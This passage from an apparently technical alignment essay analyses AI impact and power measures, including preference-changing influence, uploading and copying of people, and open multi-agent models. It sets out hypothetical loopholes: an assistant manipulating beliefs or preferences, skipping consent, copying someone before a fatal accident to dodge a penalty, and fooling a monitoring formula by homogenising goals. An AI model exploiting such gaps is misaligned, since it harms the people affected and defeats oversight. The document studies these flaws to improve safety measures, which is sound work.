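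The measure sometimes rewards making people's beliefs less accurate. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to mislead people about each other when accurate beliefs would make everyone less able to reach their goals. If Ann and Ben would cooperate only because each wrongly expects the other to, the mistake raises their scores. A possible remedy is to penalize the gap between what people believe others will do and what the robot predicts they will do. This would add a preference for truth that the power score doesn't contain.

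### Education and coercion

Suppose Ann can reach $\beta = 3$ either by taking an evening class or through an implant that the assistant has a surgeon install while she sleeps. If the results are otherwise the same, her final score is the same, because one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms makes capability depend only on the probabilities of what happens from now on, not on past events.

Before the change takes place, the measure can register one difference, which is whether the assistant asks Ann. If it offers her the implant and accepts her answer, her choice between keeping her mind as it is and changing it is worth at most 1 bit tonight. If it doesn't ask, only one result is possible and she has 0 bits. But if it asks, she may refuse. Suppose the assistant considers the two answers equally likely, in line with the 2025 paper, which draws possible goals at random, and adds up her bits from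 day to day. With four options a day, Ann averages 0.73 bits per later day if it asks and has 1.60 if it doesn't, so not asking gives the higher total by the second of those days. The formula that Heitzig and Potham use to combine moments gives the same answer if its exponents are 1 and discounting is negligible.

The class does even worse, since Ann loses up to 1.74 bits a day compared with overnight surgery if the class takes two years to have its full effect.

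So Ann's consent has some value under the measure, but only as one more option, and a small improvement that lasts for years outweighs it. The designer could record in the state whether she agreed, and forbid any operation she hadn't agreed to. That would protect her from the surgeon, but it would be harder to apply to advertising, flattery or a child's schooling, where it's less clear what counts as agreement.

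### When the AI can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues study such influence with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player and one reward function. Theirs adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states. Each $\theta$ in this set covers whatever affects a person's judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule

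$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets the AI's action $a_t$ change both the world and the person.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so showing him one scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If each step is scored by Bob's standards at that step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore converts him. But the original Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the converted Bob always wants to see them. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

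If the state includes a person's broken leg, that is enough to determine what the person can do. The AI can also work out what Bob wants at each moment if the state includes his cognitive state, but it still needs a rule for which version of Bob's preferences to use when judging the result.

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline. An AI influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how that person's reward function develops, compared with the AI doing nothing. Whether the influence is good or bad is a separate question, and in Bob's case the answer depends on what the model's numbers represent. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he hates until he has had one, the same model describes influence that many parents would approve of. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to tell from the formal structure which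 objective is right.

They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Which standards judge the outcome | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It often pays to change the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores earlier objections, so the AI may manipulate freely |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early wishes or make the later person miserable |
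| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve their wishes and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be almost all that remains |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Quick manipulation can still pay, and the AI is less capable |
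| Privileged reward | One set that the designer calls correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All the person's reachable standards | Often only doing nothing passes |

Initial reward looks safest because an AI that uses it gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, but it can still fail, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial wishes encourages him to write and keeps him writing, even though he would by then score every day at −10.

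Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A longer horizon gives the AI time to influence people slowly and benefit from it. But a shorter horizon can make clickbait the best choice when it otherwise wouldn't be, because the AI counts the immediate clicks and not the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

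### Measures that ignore what people want

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid choosing between the old Bob and the new one. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them, so their measure ignores which of the listed goals a person currently has.

This does remove one incentive to change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant maximizes her later satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead, because that is easier. An assistant that maximizes her power gains nothing by making her want easier things, because the harder goals stay on the list and count just as much.

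But the measure doesn't protect what a person wants. Suppose a drug takes away Ann's wish to travel but leaves her fully able to travel if she ever wanted to. Her power is unchanged, so the penalty is zero. This matters whenever the AI's task gives it a reason to change what people want. A shopping assistant that earns a reward for each sale can change Ann's tastes without any penalty for the change itself. Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving preference change out of a model doesn't solve the problem, because most systems that deal with people will affect their preferences anyway. A goal-agnostic measure is better than a model that assumes fixed wishes, since it at least keeps abandoned goals attainable, but their objection still applies to the change of wishes itself.

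The list of goals can also bring the problem back. Suppose it contains going out and having tea, and Ann can do either. Locking the front door reduces her power from 1 bit to 0. If the designer lists eight ways of taking tea as separate goals, the same lock reduces her power from 3.17 bits to 3, so the measured loss from imprisoning her is about a sixth as large. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list is open to this sort of distortion and manipulation. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which removes the separate list, but the number of tea goals then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

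A designer could instead limit the list to goals that Ann is able to have. If the drug then removes one of four attainable goals, the measure records a loss of 0.42 bits. But if she keeps all four and the AI implants four more attainable goals, such as collecting four kinds of stamps, the measure records a gain of one bit, so the rule that protects her existing goals also rewards the AI for giving her new ones.

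Something similar happens if the AI learns which goals people really have. Heitzig and Potham consider a compromise in which the AI weights each goal by its current estimate of the probability that the person has it. Suppose Ann can always stay at home and succeeds in traveling half the time. With equal weights, the expected value of her squared capabilities is 0.625, or −0.68 bits. If the assistant persuades her that she only wants to stay at home, the figure becomes 1, or 0 bits. With the original unweighted sum, persuading her doesn't change the result.

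Monitoring has a similar weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using records of a deployed system to estimate how much people's behavior reveals about their goals, as a sign of the power they retain. The estimate uses the share of episodes in which people attain the goal they are pursuing and the average number of listed goals that each episode fulfills. With four equally common goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one fulfilled goal per episode, behavior reveals at least 1.37 bits. If the system persuades everyone to pursue the same easy goal, and they always attain it, the formula gives 2 bits, its maximum. The true figure is 0, because everyone's goal is known before observing their behavior. The formula fails because it assumes that all goals are equally likely, which is no longer true after the persuasion. An operator would have to check how varied people's goals are as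 well as how often they succeed.

Combining power with ParetoUD would block some of these changes. The assistant could give Ann the drug only if both the woman who wants to travel and the woman who doesn't would rate the result at least as highly as leaving her alone. The rule is much too strict for Cara, whose wishes will change many times before she is grown. If at four she would rather stay at home than start school, that preference alone is enough to prevent the assistant from enrolling her.

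## Uploading and copying

Uploading a person means scanning their brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If someone did this to Ben, the designer of an impact measure could count the resulting program as Ben, as a new agent, or as no agent at all.

### Ways to upload a person

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several procedures. In destructive uploading, which many people expect to become possible first, technicians freeze the brain, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a simulation. In gradual uploading, tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading needs a scanner that can record a living brain in fine detail without harming it, so the original person survives. Reconstructive uploading works from records such as brain scans, videos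 and letters. Anyone with spare hardware can then copy the program that any of these procedures produces.

### Three entries for one upload

Suppose Ann and Ben have 2 bits of power each, Ben has a destructive upload, and the program has 3 bits. The designer could enter the event in the measure as

- a death and a birth, so that Ben stays on the list at 0 bits and a new agent joins at 3;
- a modification, so that Ben is still the same agent and his score rises from 2 to 3;
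- a departure, so that Ben leaves the list as if he had moved abroad, and the program counts as equipment.

The table gives the total, Heitzig and Potham's aggregate $P$ with $\xi = 1$, and the penalty $L$, which adds up each listed person's loss compared with a baseline without the upload.

| Entry | Total | $P$ | $L$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No upload | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Death and birth | 5 | −0.46 | 2 |
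| Modification | 5 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Departure | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The physical event is the same in the last three rows, but $P$ falls by 1.46, rises by 0.42 or rises by 1 depending on the entry. The total is the same for a death and a birth as for a modification, and $L$ is the same for a modification as for a departure. Departure gives the highest $P$ only because $P$ goes up whenever somebody leaves the list. If the designer removed Ben from the list when he died, a death and a birth would give the same $P$ as a modification, because the list would contain the same two scores.

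Recording the upload as a departure makes most sense if the program has no experiences. Chalmers argues that it would have them. Suppose robots replace Ben's neurons one by one with parts that behave exactly as the neurons did. If he lost consciousness through this process, it would either vanish when one particular neuron was replaced or fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, and concludes that Ben would most likely stay conscious. Some philosophers think that only living tissue can be conscious, and would reject this conclusion.

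### Is the program Ben?

A theory of personal identity gives the conditions under which someone today is the same person as someone tomorrow. Biological theories require the brain or the organism to survive, so under them Ben's upload is a death. Psychological theories require the right kind of continuity between mental states, such as memories, so under them the upload is a modification as long as the program is conscious. Closest-continuer theories identify Ben with whichever later being is most closely related to him, which is his original body if it survives and otherwise the program.

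Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives a machine that destroys them and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Among those who held a psychological theory of personal identity, 67% called this survival and 22% called it death, compared with 12% and 70% among those who held a biological theory. A designer's choice of theory therefore largely determines whether an impact measure counts the event as a death.

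The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive a destructive upload. Ben would go from a clinic to a distant server without passing through the places in between, and ordinary objects such as chairs don't move like that. But a company can move its registered office from one city to another overnight and still be the same company. The objection therefore needs a further reason to think that people are more like chairs than companies.

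Gradual uploading provides the best argument on the other side. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Ben's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all. It is also hard to see why it should matter if the surgeons did the work in hours or seconds instead. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, extend this argument to destructive scanning. They imagine tiny devices that learn what every neuron does and then replace all the neurons at once. Technicians could instead freeze the brain at that moment, scan it and build an identical device elsewhere. Wiley and Koene see no reasonable distinction between the two, so they conclude that gradual replacement and scanning either both preserve the person or both fail to.

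Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one at a time, most people would say it is still the same ship, but they might not say so of a duplicate built from scratch. He leans toward thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it.

If the designer treats gradual uploading as a modification and scanning as a death, the measure needs a cutoff between the two. With a cutoff of one day, the penalty under $L$ is 2 bits for uploading Ben in 23 hours and zero for uploading him in 25 hours, so the AI would take 25 hours. The designer could instead treat survival as a matter of degree and add a penalty of 0.02 bits for each monthly operation. After 100 months the total would equal the penalty for killing him, although neither Ben nor Ann had noticed any change. By the same reasoning, the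 ordinary replacement of matter in Ann's brain would count as a slow death.

A more cautious designer could record every upload as a death until there is good evidence that people survive it. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, contrast such caution with "metaphysical daring", which means betting that one's mind will survive the move to silicon. They think a pluralistic society should respect both attitudes, which suggests recording Ben's upload according to his own view. But then the assistant could remove a penalty of 2 bits by persuading him that he would survive. Asking the whole population wouldn't be neutral either. Schneider and Mandik point out that daring people may make many more copies of themselves and so outcompete cautious ones, and those copies would presumably share the daring view.

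### When one person becomes two

If the upload is nondestructive, Ben goes home to Ann while a program with the same memories starts running on a server. Philosophers call this fission. If both were identical to the old Ben, they would be identical to each other, but they soon have different memories. Chalmers sets out the pessimist's argument that the program isn't Ben while his body is alive, and that destroying the body can't turn the program into him.

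Derek Parfit's answer was that identity is not what matters in survival. In his example, surgeons put the two halves of one brain into two bodies. The original person is identical to neither of the resulting people, but is related to both in every way that matters for survival. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply, but it doesn't settle whether the program has the same right as Ben to his house and friends.

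Suppose that after a month the assistant causes an accident that kills Ben's body, while the program continues with 3 bits. The theories then give very different penalties. Under a biological theory, Ben loses 2 bits. Under a closest-continuer theory, the program becomes Ben when his body dies, so he loses nothing. On Parfit's view, most of what matters continues, apart from a month of memories, so the penalty should be small. An assistant that follows either of the last two could therefore avoid most or all of the penalty for killing someone by copying them first.

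The designer can prevent this by listing the two Bens as separate agents as soon as they separate. With the stepwise baseline, both then appear on each side of every later comparison, and killing either one carries a penalty, whichever theory of identity is right. This doesn't help with a destructive upload, because the two never exist at the same time. It also makes the penalty depend on timing. If the designer treats destructive uploading as a modification, destroying Ben's body during the scan carries no penalty under $L$, but destroying it an hour later carries a penalty of 2 bits.

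### A million copies of Ben

If a measure lists every copy separately, anyone with enough hardware can change the population size. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that people can copy software quickly and exactly, and can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

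Suppose a million copies of Ben are running, and Ann and each copy have 2 bits. An AI that maximizes the total could take away all of Ann's options if this gave each copy slightly more than two millionths of a bit. The average has the same problem, since it falls by only about two millionths of a bit when Ann loses both of her bits.

Under $P$, every copy counts as a harm. $P$ is −17.93 for Ann and the million copies, compared with 1 for Ann and Ben alone. $P$ also doesn't protect Ann, because if she falls to 0 bits, a gain of about four millionths of a bit for each copy offsets her loss.

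Copies can also replace each other very quickly. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to "obsolete" minds being deleted and newer ones being run immediately on the same hardware, whereas producing a human baby takes nine months. Suppose a company replaces one 2-bit program every night. If $L$ counts each replacement as a death and a birth, the penalty is 730 bits a year. If it counts each one as an upgrade of the same person, and the newer program has at least as much power, the penalty is zero. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

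### Sharing one person's weight

One possible repair is to give each original person a single share and divide it equally among their copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates so that no one can win by making more voters.

It works less well as a measure of harm. If Ben has 999 copies, taking away all of the biological Ben's options counts as a loss of only 0.002 bits, so an assistant could make the harm look negligible by copying him first. The rule also works badly once the copies diverge. After thirty years, one copy may run a bakery while another has moved abroad and started a family. They share little except memories of their life before the scan, but each still counts for a thousandth of a person. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* compares copying with the division of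 an embryo into twins. Identical twins also have a single origin, and nobody thinks that an injury to one of them matters half as much as an injury to anyone else.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) separates a mind's political power from its moral status. It suggests that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, even if those copies matter as much as similar minds with a different origin. The same distinction applies to impact measures. A limit on votes can discourage copying without implying that hurting a copy is nearly harmless.

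Another fix is to split a share only when somebody copies its holder. If someone copies Ben into a program, he and the program each get half of his share. If someone then copies the program, the two programs get a quarter each and Ben keeps his half. This protects Ben from dilution when others copy the program, but it makes the weights depend on the order of events. If both programs had been made from Ben at once, all three would have a third. A program that is copied once a day, keeping half its share each time, has less than a millionth of its original share after twenty days.

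Deletion causes another problem. Suppose Ben and one program have half a share each and equal scores. If somebody deletes the program and its half goes to Ben, the weighted total doesn't change, so the measure counts no loss from the deletion. If the half disappears instead, Ben counts as half a person for the rest of his life, although he is now the only Ben.

The designer could instead discount copies only while they are identical. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes a type from its tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. Walker thinks uploading preserves a person's type but not the token. A measure that counts types would treat a million identical Bens as one person and count them separately once they differ.

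This discount is hard to defend for well-being. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so two identical copies in pain would be twice as bad as one. The discount is easier to defend for power. Suppose two exact copies of Ben receive identical inputs, run without randomness and have four options each. They always choose the same option, so only four combined results are possible instead of 16, and together they have 2 bits instead of 4. If they diverge until they agree nine times out of ten, with every option equally common, they have 2.63 bits together. Once they choose independently, they have the full 4 bits.

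Of the three repairs, this one handles drift best, because the weight of the copies rises gradually as they become different people. But the formula would also give Ann and Ben less weight if they happened to agree about everything. It also lets an AI keep the weight of a million copies low by preventing them from developing separate lives. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes software that could reset a whole virtual community, including its people, to an earlier state. If the AI reset every copy to the same saved state each morning and gave them identical inputs, the formula would permanently count a million people as one.

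Weights cannot fully solve the problem of copying. If every copy has the weight of an ordinary person, a million copies outweigh Ann. If the copies together have at most one person's weight, each has at most a millionth of it on average. Giving too little weight to copies that have drifted apart seems the worse mistake, since they are now different people who can be harmed separately. The remaining option is to control the number of copies when somebody makes them. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about elections. Once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society has to change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production.

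### A thousand moves in one step

Even a single upload may not fit the model. Ben's old action set includes climbing stairs, which he can't do without a robot body. His new set might include sending hundreds of messages at once, which a fixed model doesn't include. His inputs also change, from light and sound to whatever data the computer supplies.

The program might also run much faster than a brain. Shulman and Bostrom expect humanlike digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions of times faster, given enough hardware. In a stochastic game, however, each agent takes one action per round. If a round lasts one second and Ben runs a thousand times faster than Ann, he makes a thousand choices in the time she makes one. With four options for each choice, he has $4^{1000}$ possible sequences. If each sequence led to a different result, his score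 would be 2,000 bits, compared with 2 for Ann.

This also breaks Turner's step-by-step rule for attributing effects. Suppose the assistant gives Ben control of a robot arm next to a vase, and Ben breaks the vase within the same second. He can do this in only one of the two simulations for that step, the one where the assistant hands over the arm, so the rule attributes the broken vase to the assistant even though Ben decided to break it. If Ben had run at human speed and waited until the next step, the rule would not have attributed it to the assistant.

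The designer could shorten the round to a thousandth of a second and record Ann as doing nothing in most rounds. The discount factor would then need adjusting, because a factor of 0.99 per round, applied a thousand times a second, reduces a goal one second away to 0.00004 of its value. That adjustment is easy, but deciding whose time the discount should follow is harder. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so one second for Ann is almost 17 minutes for Ben. With a discount factor of 0.999 per subjective second and $\zeta = 2$, if everything is delayed by one second, Ann loses 0.003 bits and Ben loses 2.9. Under $L$, the assistant would then make Ann wait a quarter of an hour if that saved Ben one second.

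If the designer adds up scores over subjective time, running Ben a thousand times faster has the same effect on the total as making a thousand copies of him. None of the rules for sharing weight among copies prevents this, because there is still only one Ben. Adding up scores over clock time would prevent it, but a one-day power cut would then count equally for Ann and Ben, even though Ben would miss almost three years of life.

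### The operator's control

Karnofsky points out that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. The operator can easily raise Ben's score. If Ben lives in a virtual house where four doors lead to four rooms, he has 2 bits. Adding rooms until there are 1,024 takes only a little storage and raises his score to 10 bits, even if he can no longer affect anything outside the house.

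The operator can also take power away without lowering the score. Karnofsky imagines rulers who program a virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever somebody else is about to take power. Suppose the reset comes one second after Ben wins an election. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts a goal as attained as soon as it holds, however briefly. Winning therefore still counts as something Ben can do, although the reset erases the result and his memory of it.

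If the assistant operates the server, the inaction baseline depends on whether the server keeps running when the assistant does nothing. If the server stops without regular attention, Ben has 0 bits in the baseline, so nothing the assistant does to him counts as a loss. If the server keeps running, Ben keeps his rooms in the baseline, and the measure penalizes the assistant for taking them away.

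## Models in which agents can appear, disappear and divide

A designer can model births and deaths with a fixed list of agents by making the list long enough at the start. This padded model has an entry for every agent that might ever exist and for everything those agents might ever do or perceive, and the state of the world marks which entries are in use. If the designer knows an upper limit on the number of agents, actions and inputs, the padded model can make exactly the same predictions as a model whose list changes.

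### Slots for everyone

In a padded model, each possible agent has a slot, and every slot has the same action set, which includes doing nothing. When Ben dies, the state marks his slot as absent. From then on, the transition rule ignores whatever action the slot contains:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{Ben}}, a_{\text{others}}) = P(s' \mid s, \varnothing, a_{\text{others}}) \quad \text{for every action } a_{\text{Ben}}.$$

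His slot receives only a blank as input. If Ann's legs become paralyzed instead, her slot stays occupied, and the same equation holds for her leg movements but not for her other actions. Both descriptions give the exact probability of everything that can happen afterward. Cara's slot is empty until she is born, and then more and more of her actions have effects.

A designer can turn a model with a changing list of agents into a padded one by giving every slot all the actions that any agent ever has, and treating an unavailable action as doing nothing. This conversion doesn't change the probabilities of later events.

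*Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, by Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, uses this device for teams fighting wildfires without radio contact. A unit that runs out of water leaves, and the others model it as doing nothing until it comes back. No new units join. If a fire that two units should be shrinking keeps burning at the same intensity, one unit can infer that the other has probably left, and each further observation of this kind strengthens that belief. Units can also learn how quickly their neighbors use up water, and so predict when they will leave.

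Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that a unit which has left looks the same as one that has chosen not to act. This drawback hardly matters for deciding which fire to fight, but it matters a good deal for an impact measure. Ben does nothing when he is asleep or dead, but only death takes away what he could have done. The assistant therefore needs evidence about whether Ben's slot is occupied, and watching what he does may not provide it.

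### What padding costs

The most obvious problem is the number of states. If each of 40 possible people is either present or absent, there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, for every state of the rest of the world. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019) use the same number of neighbors in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* to show why tracking every combination fails. In their firefighting example, they store each firefighter's presence in a separate model of that firefighter, so the problem grows only in proportion to the size of the team.

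Their planner also models a random sample of the team and extrapolates to the rest. It has to model 34 of 50 similar firefighters to predict, with 95% confidence, the share that will take each action to within 10 percentage points. In simulations with up to 50 agents, the planner scored higher than both comparison methods in four of five set-ups and matched the better one in the fifth. In all but the simplest set-up, modeling fewer neighbors improved the results because the planner could use the time saved to simulate more possible futures.

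Sampling suits a firefighter, who needs to know how many others will turn up but not which ones. It suits an impact measure less well, because a random sample of 34 people out of 50 misses any particular person 32% of the time. The person missed could be the one with the least power, on whom Heitzig and Potham's aggregate mostly depends.

Another drawback is that the designer has to foresee every change to an agent. The designer can easily add a spare action to Ann's slot in case she gains a new ability, but the transition rule must then specify what that action does in every state. Nobody can specify this for an implant that no one has thought of yet.

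The slots can also run out. When the 41st person is born into a model with 40 slots, the designer can leave that person out or reuse a dead person's slot. Reusing slots is dangerous if the measure compares people slot by slot. If Ben dies with 2 bits of power and Cara takes over his slot with 3, the power recorded for that slot rises by 1 bit, so the penalty for Ben's death is zero.

Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, call padding "a workaround rather than a solution", although they use it. They trained two standard learning algorithms on a firefighting task for 160,000 episodes. Both got the most reward when nothing about the team or the fires changed, less when firefighters left to recharge, and the least when agents, fires and equipment all changed. These results aren't clear evidence against padding,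 because a fire is also harder to put out when some firefighters are away.

Finally, a padded model needs a score for every empty slot. As in the household example, scoring the unborn at zero bits can make a birth count as a gain instead of a loss. Padding makes this choice easy to overlook, because a sum over all slots includes the empty ones unless the designer excludes them.

### Making the list part of the state

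The alternative is to let the state determine who exists. The stochastic game then needs four changes:

- a set $N(s)$ of the agents present in state $s$, with names taken from an unlimited supply;
- an action set $A_i(s)$ and a perception set $O_i(s)$ for each agent $i$ in $N(s)$;
- a transition rule that takes one action from each agent in $N(s)$ and produces a next state $s'$, which may have a different set $N(s')$;
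- a record of descent, stored in the state, with links that show where each agent came from.

The links should describe what physically happened, such as "same body", "child of", "scanned from" or "built by". The designer can decide separately which links make two agents the same person.

When Cara is born, $N(s)$ gains a new name with "child of" links to Ann and Ben, and her two sets start small. When Ben dies, $N(s)$ loses his name, and the only later agents with links to him are any children or copies. Ann's surgery does not change the names. A "same body" link connects her before and after the operation, and the new state gives her new action and perception sets. When Ben is destructively uploaded, his name disappears and a new one appears with a "scanned from" link to him. If his body survives, two links lead back to the old Ben, one from his body and one from the program. Copying the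 program adds more branches, so the record also contains the information a designer would need to divide one person's weight among copies.

The record also helps assign responsibility. A rule that penalizes the assistant for what other agents do could treat a machine with a "built by" link to the assistant differently from a child of Ann and Ben. The rule would miss some cases, because the assistant can help bring about a birth without being anyone's parent.

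"Same body" links make comparisons with a baseline clearer for anyone alive when the two worlds separated. With the stepwise baseline, both worlds start from the same state at each step. If the links from a person in each world lead back to the same person in that state, the two are counterparts, and the measure can compare their scores without matching slot numbers. The links don't help with people conceived after the worlds separate, so Cara and Dora still need a separate rule.

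A state-dependent list removes the limit on how many agents there can be, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the designer lacks. The model still needs a way to work out what Ann can do after surgery, and a rule written before anybody thought of sensing magnetic north won't add that sense to her perception set. The designer also needs a policy that describes how people who didn't exist when the model was built will act. One practical option is a single model of human decisions that takes a person's age, health and surroundings as inputs, so it applies to Cara as soon as she appears.

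### Open agent systems

Researchers who study teams of robots and programs have fairly recently built several models with changing membership. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that virtually all the work it covered assumed a constant number of agents. Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of openness: agents may come and go, tasks may come and go, and agents' types (their capabilities) may change. OASYS, a research project on such systems, cites robots that lose abilities through damage as an example of a change of type, and Ann's surgery would be another.

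One of these models is the open Dec-POMDP, which describes a cooperating team whose members each see only part of the situation. It starts from a population $\{1, \dots, n\}$ and lets a changing subset $I$ of it take part. A single rule,

$$\phi(s', o', I' \mid a, s, I),$$

gives the probability of the next state $s'$, the members' next observations $o'$ and the next subset $I'$. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, add tasks that come and go, and action sets that depend on the state. A member who is away does nothing and perceives nothing, and resumes the same memory on returning.

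This is still partly a padded model, because the designer lists the whole population in advance. It also represents both a holiday and a death as absence from $I$, with the only difference being how likely the person is to return. A measure that scored only those present would therefore record the loss of one person whenever Ben went away for a week.

TANDEM trains such teams using a neural network called a critic, which estimates how well the team will do. During training, the critic can use information that the agents won't have when they act. TANDEM runs it once with all the information and once with only what an agent can see. It brings in the fuller estimate only where the two disagree about whether an action was better or worse than expected. On a small wildfire grid where firefighters and fires came and went, TANDEM's teams scored 290.1, against 284.5 for the best of six other methods.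 With more frequent fires, another method had a slightly higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The network's design is more relevant here than the scores because it doesn't need a fixed list of agents. The critic takes one input for each agent present, and all the agents share one policy. An impact measure would need roughly this kind of design to predict newcomers' behavior.

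Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, drop the fixed population as well. Their model rebuilds the game whenever the set of agents $N^t$ or the set of tasks $X^t$ changes:

$$M^t = \Psi(M, X^t, N^t).$$

The function $\Psi$ takes a base game $M$ and produces new states, actions, transition rules and rewards. Each agent then summarizes the current team by the average, spread, minimum and maximum of its members' features, and uses the summary to score every current fire. Because each fire gets its own score, the number of fires needs no limit. Policies trained on one grid size carried over to other sizes more consistently than those of competing methods.

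When a firefighter leaves, PLATO removes that firefighter from the state and deletes the corresponding reward function. This is sensible for a team that must continue with its remaining members, but it would be a serious mistake in an impact measure, because deleting Ben's score when he dies also deletes the evidence that he lost anything.

Researchers have paid less attention to changes in an agent's capabilities. TANDEM and PLATO both leave them to future work, while *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (2026) describes a competition for open systems that added them to its wildfire task as a bonus track. Saleh Abadi and Soh treat a change of capability as similar to replacing the agent, because the team has to reassess what that member contributes. An impact measure that did the same would count Ann's surgery as a death and a birth.

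Two other lines of work deal with agents or objects that the designer can't list. In open ad hoc teamwork, which Rahman and colleagues studied in 2021 with graph-based learning, an agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates who may come and go. BLOG, a modeling language that Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets a model include a probability distribution over how many objects exist. A program can then use radar blips to estimate how many aircraft there are and which blips come from the same aircraft.

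Researchers built these systems for teamwork or inference, and none measures impact. They show that a model can handle a changing list of agents, but they provide no way to judge how bad it is when an agent disappears.

### Scoring whoever comes next

Instead of tracking particular people, a designer can score how well the AI leaves things for whoever comes afterward, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do with their probability-weighted value functions. In the basic version, the AI acts alone until its task ends and the others act after that. Its reward is

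$$r'(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s'),$$

where $r_1$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ is the return that a later agent with value function $V$ can expect from state $s'$. The AI receives the second term only if $s'$ ends its task. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much its own task and the others' prospects count.

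They tested this in a grid world where two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory in order to build a box. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent finishes its box and leaves with the key. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, it returns the key before leaving, and with a larger value it also brings extra materials for the second agent.

In another version, both agents move at the same time, and the second follows a fixed policy. If the first agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the other scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the first agent returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Above $\alpha_2 = 1$, it lets the other agent use the key first, which lowers its own score from −25 to −33 and raises the other's from −33 to −25.

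Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider two replacements for the average over value functions. One uses only the lowest $V(s')$ among the value functions with nonzero probability. The other gives no credit for making anyone better off than in the initial state, by replacing $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$. In an example where several agents will want to play with a doll, the average leads the AI to leave the doll near most of them. The worst-case version minimizes the longest walk any agent would need to reach it, and the version that gives no credit for improvements leaves the doll where it was.

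This approach works best when the AI's actions don't affect who comes next. Suppose the assistant will leave Ann and Ben's house to one of two equally likely tenants. One uses a wheelchair and can expect a return of 2, and the other can expect 6, so the average is 4. Building a ramp would raise the first tenant's return to 5 and the average to 5.5. If the designer lets the probabilities depend on the assistant's actions, the assistant could instead arrange the viewings so that the wheelchair user has only a 10% chance of moving in. The average would then be 5.6, so the assistant would choose to keep that tenant out rather than build the ramp. Fixed probabilities remove this incentive, but they give the wrong forecast whenever the assistant affects who moves in.

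If a value function belongs to a particular person, such as Cara, the designer faces the familiar problem of choosing its value in states where she doesn't exist.

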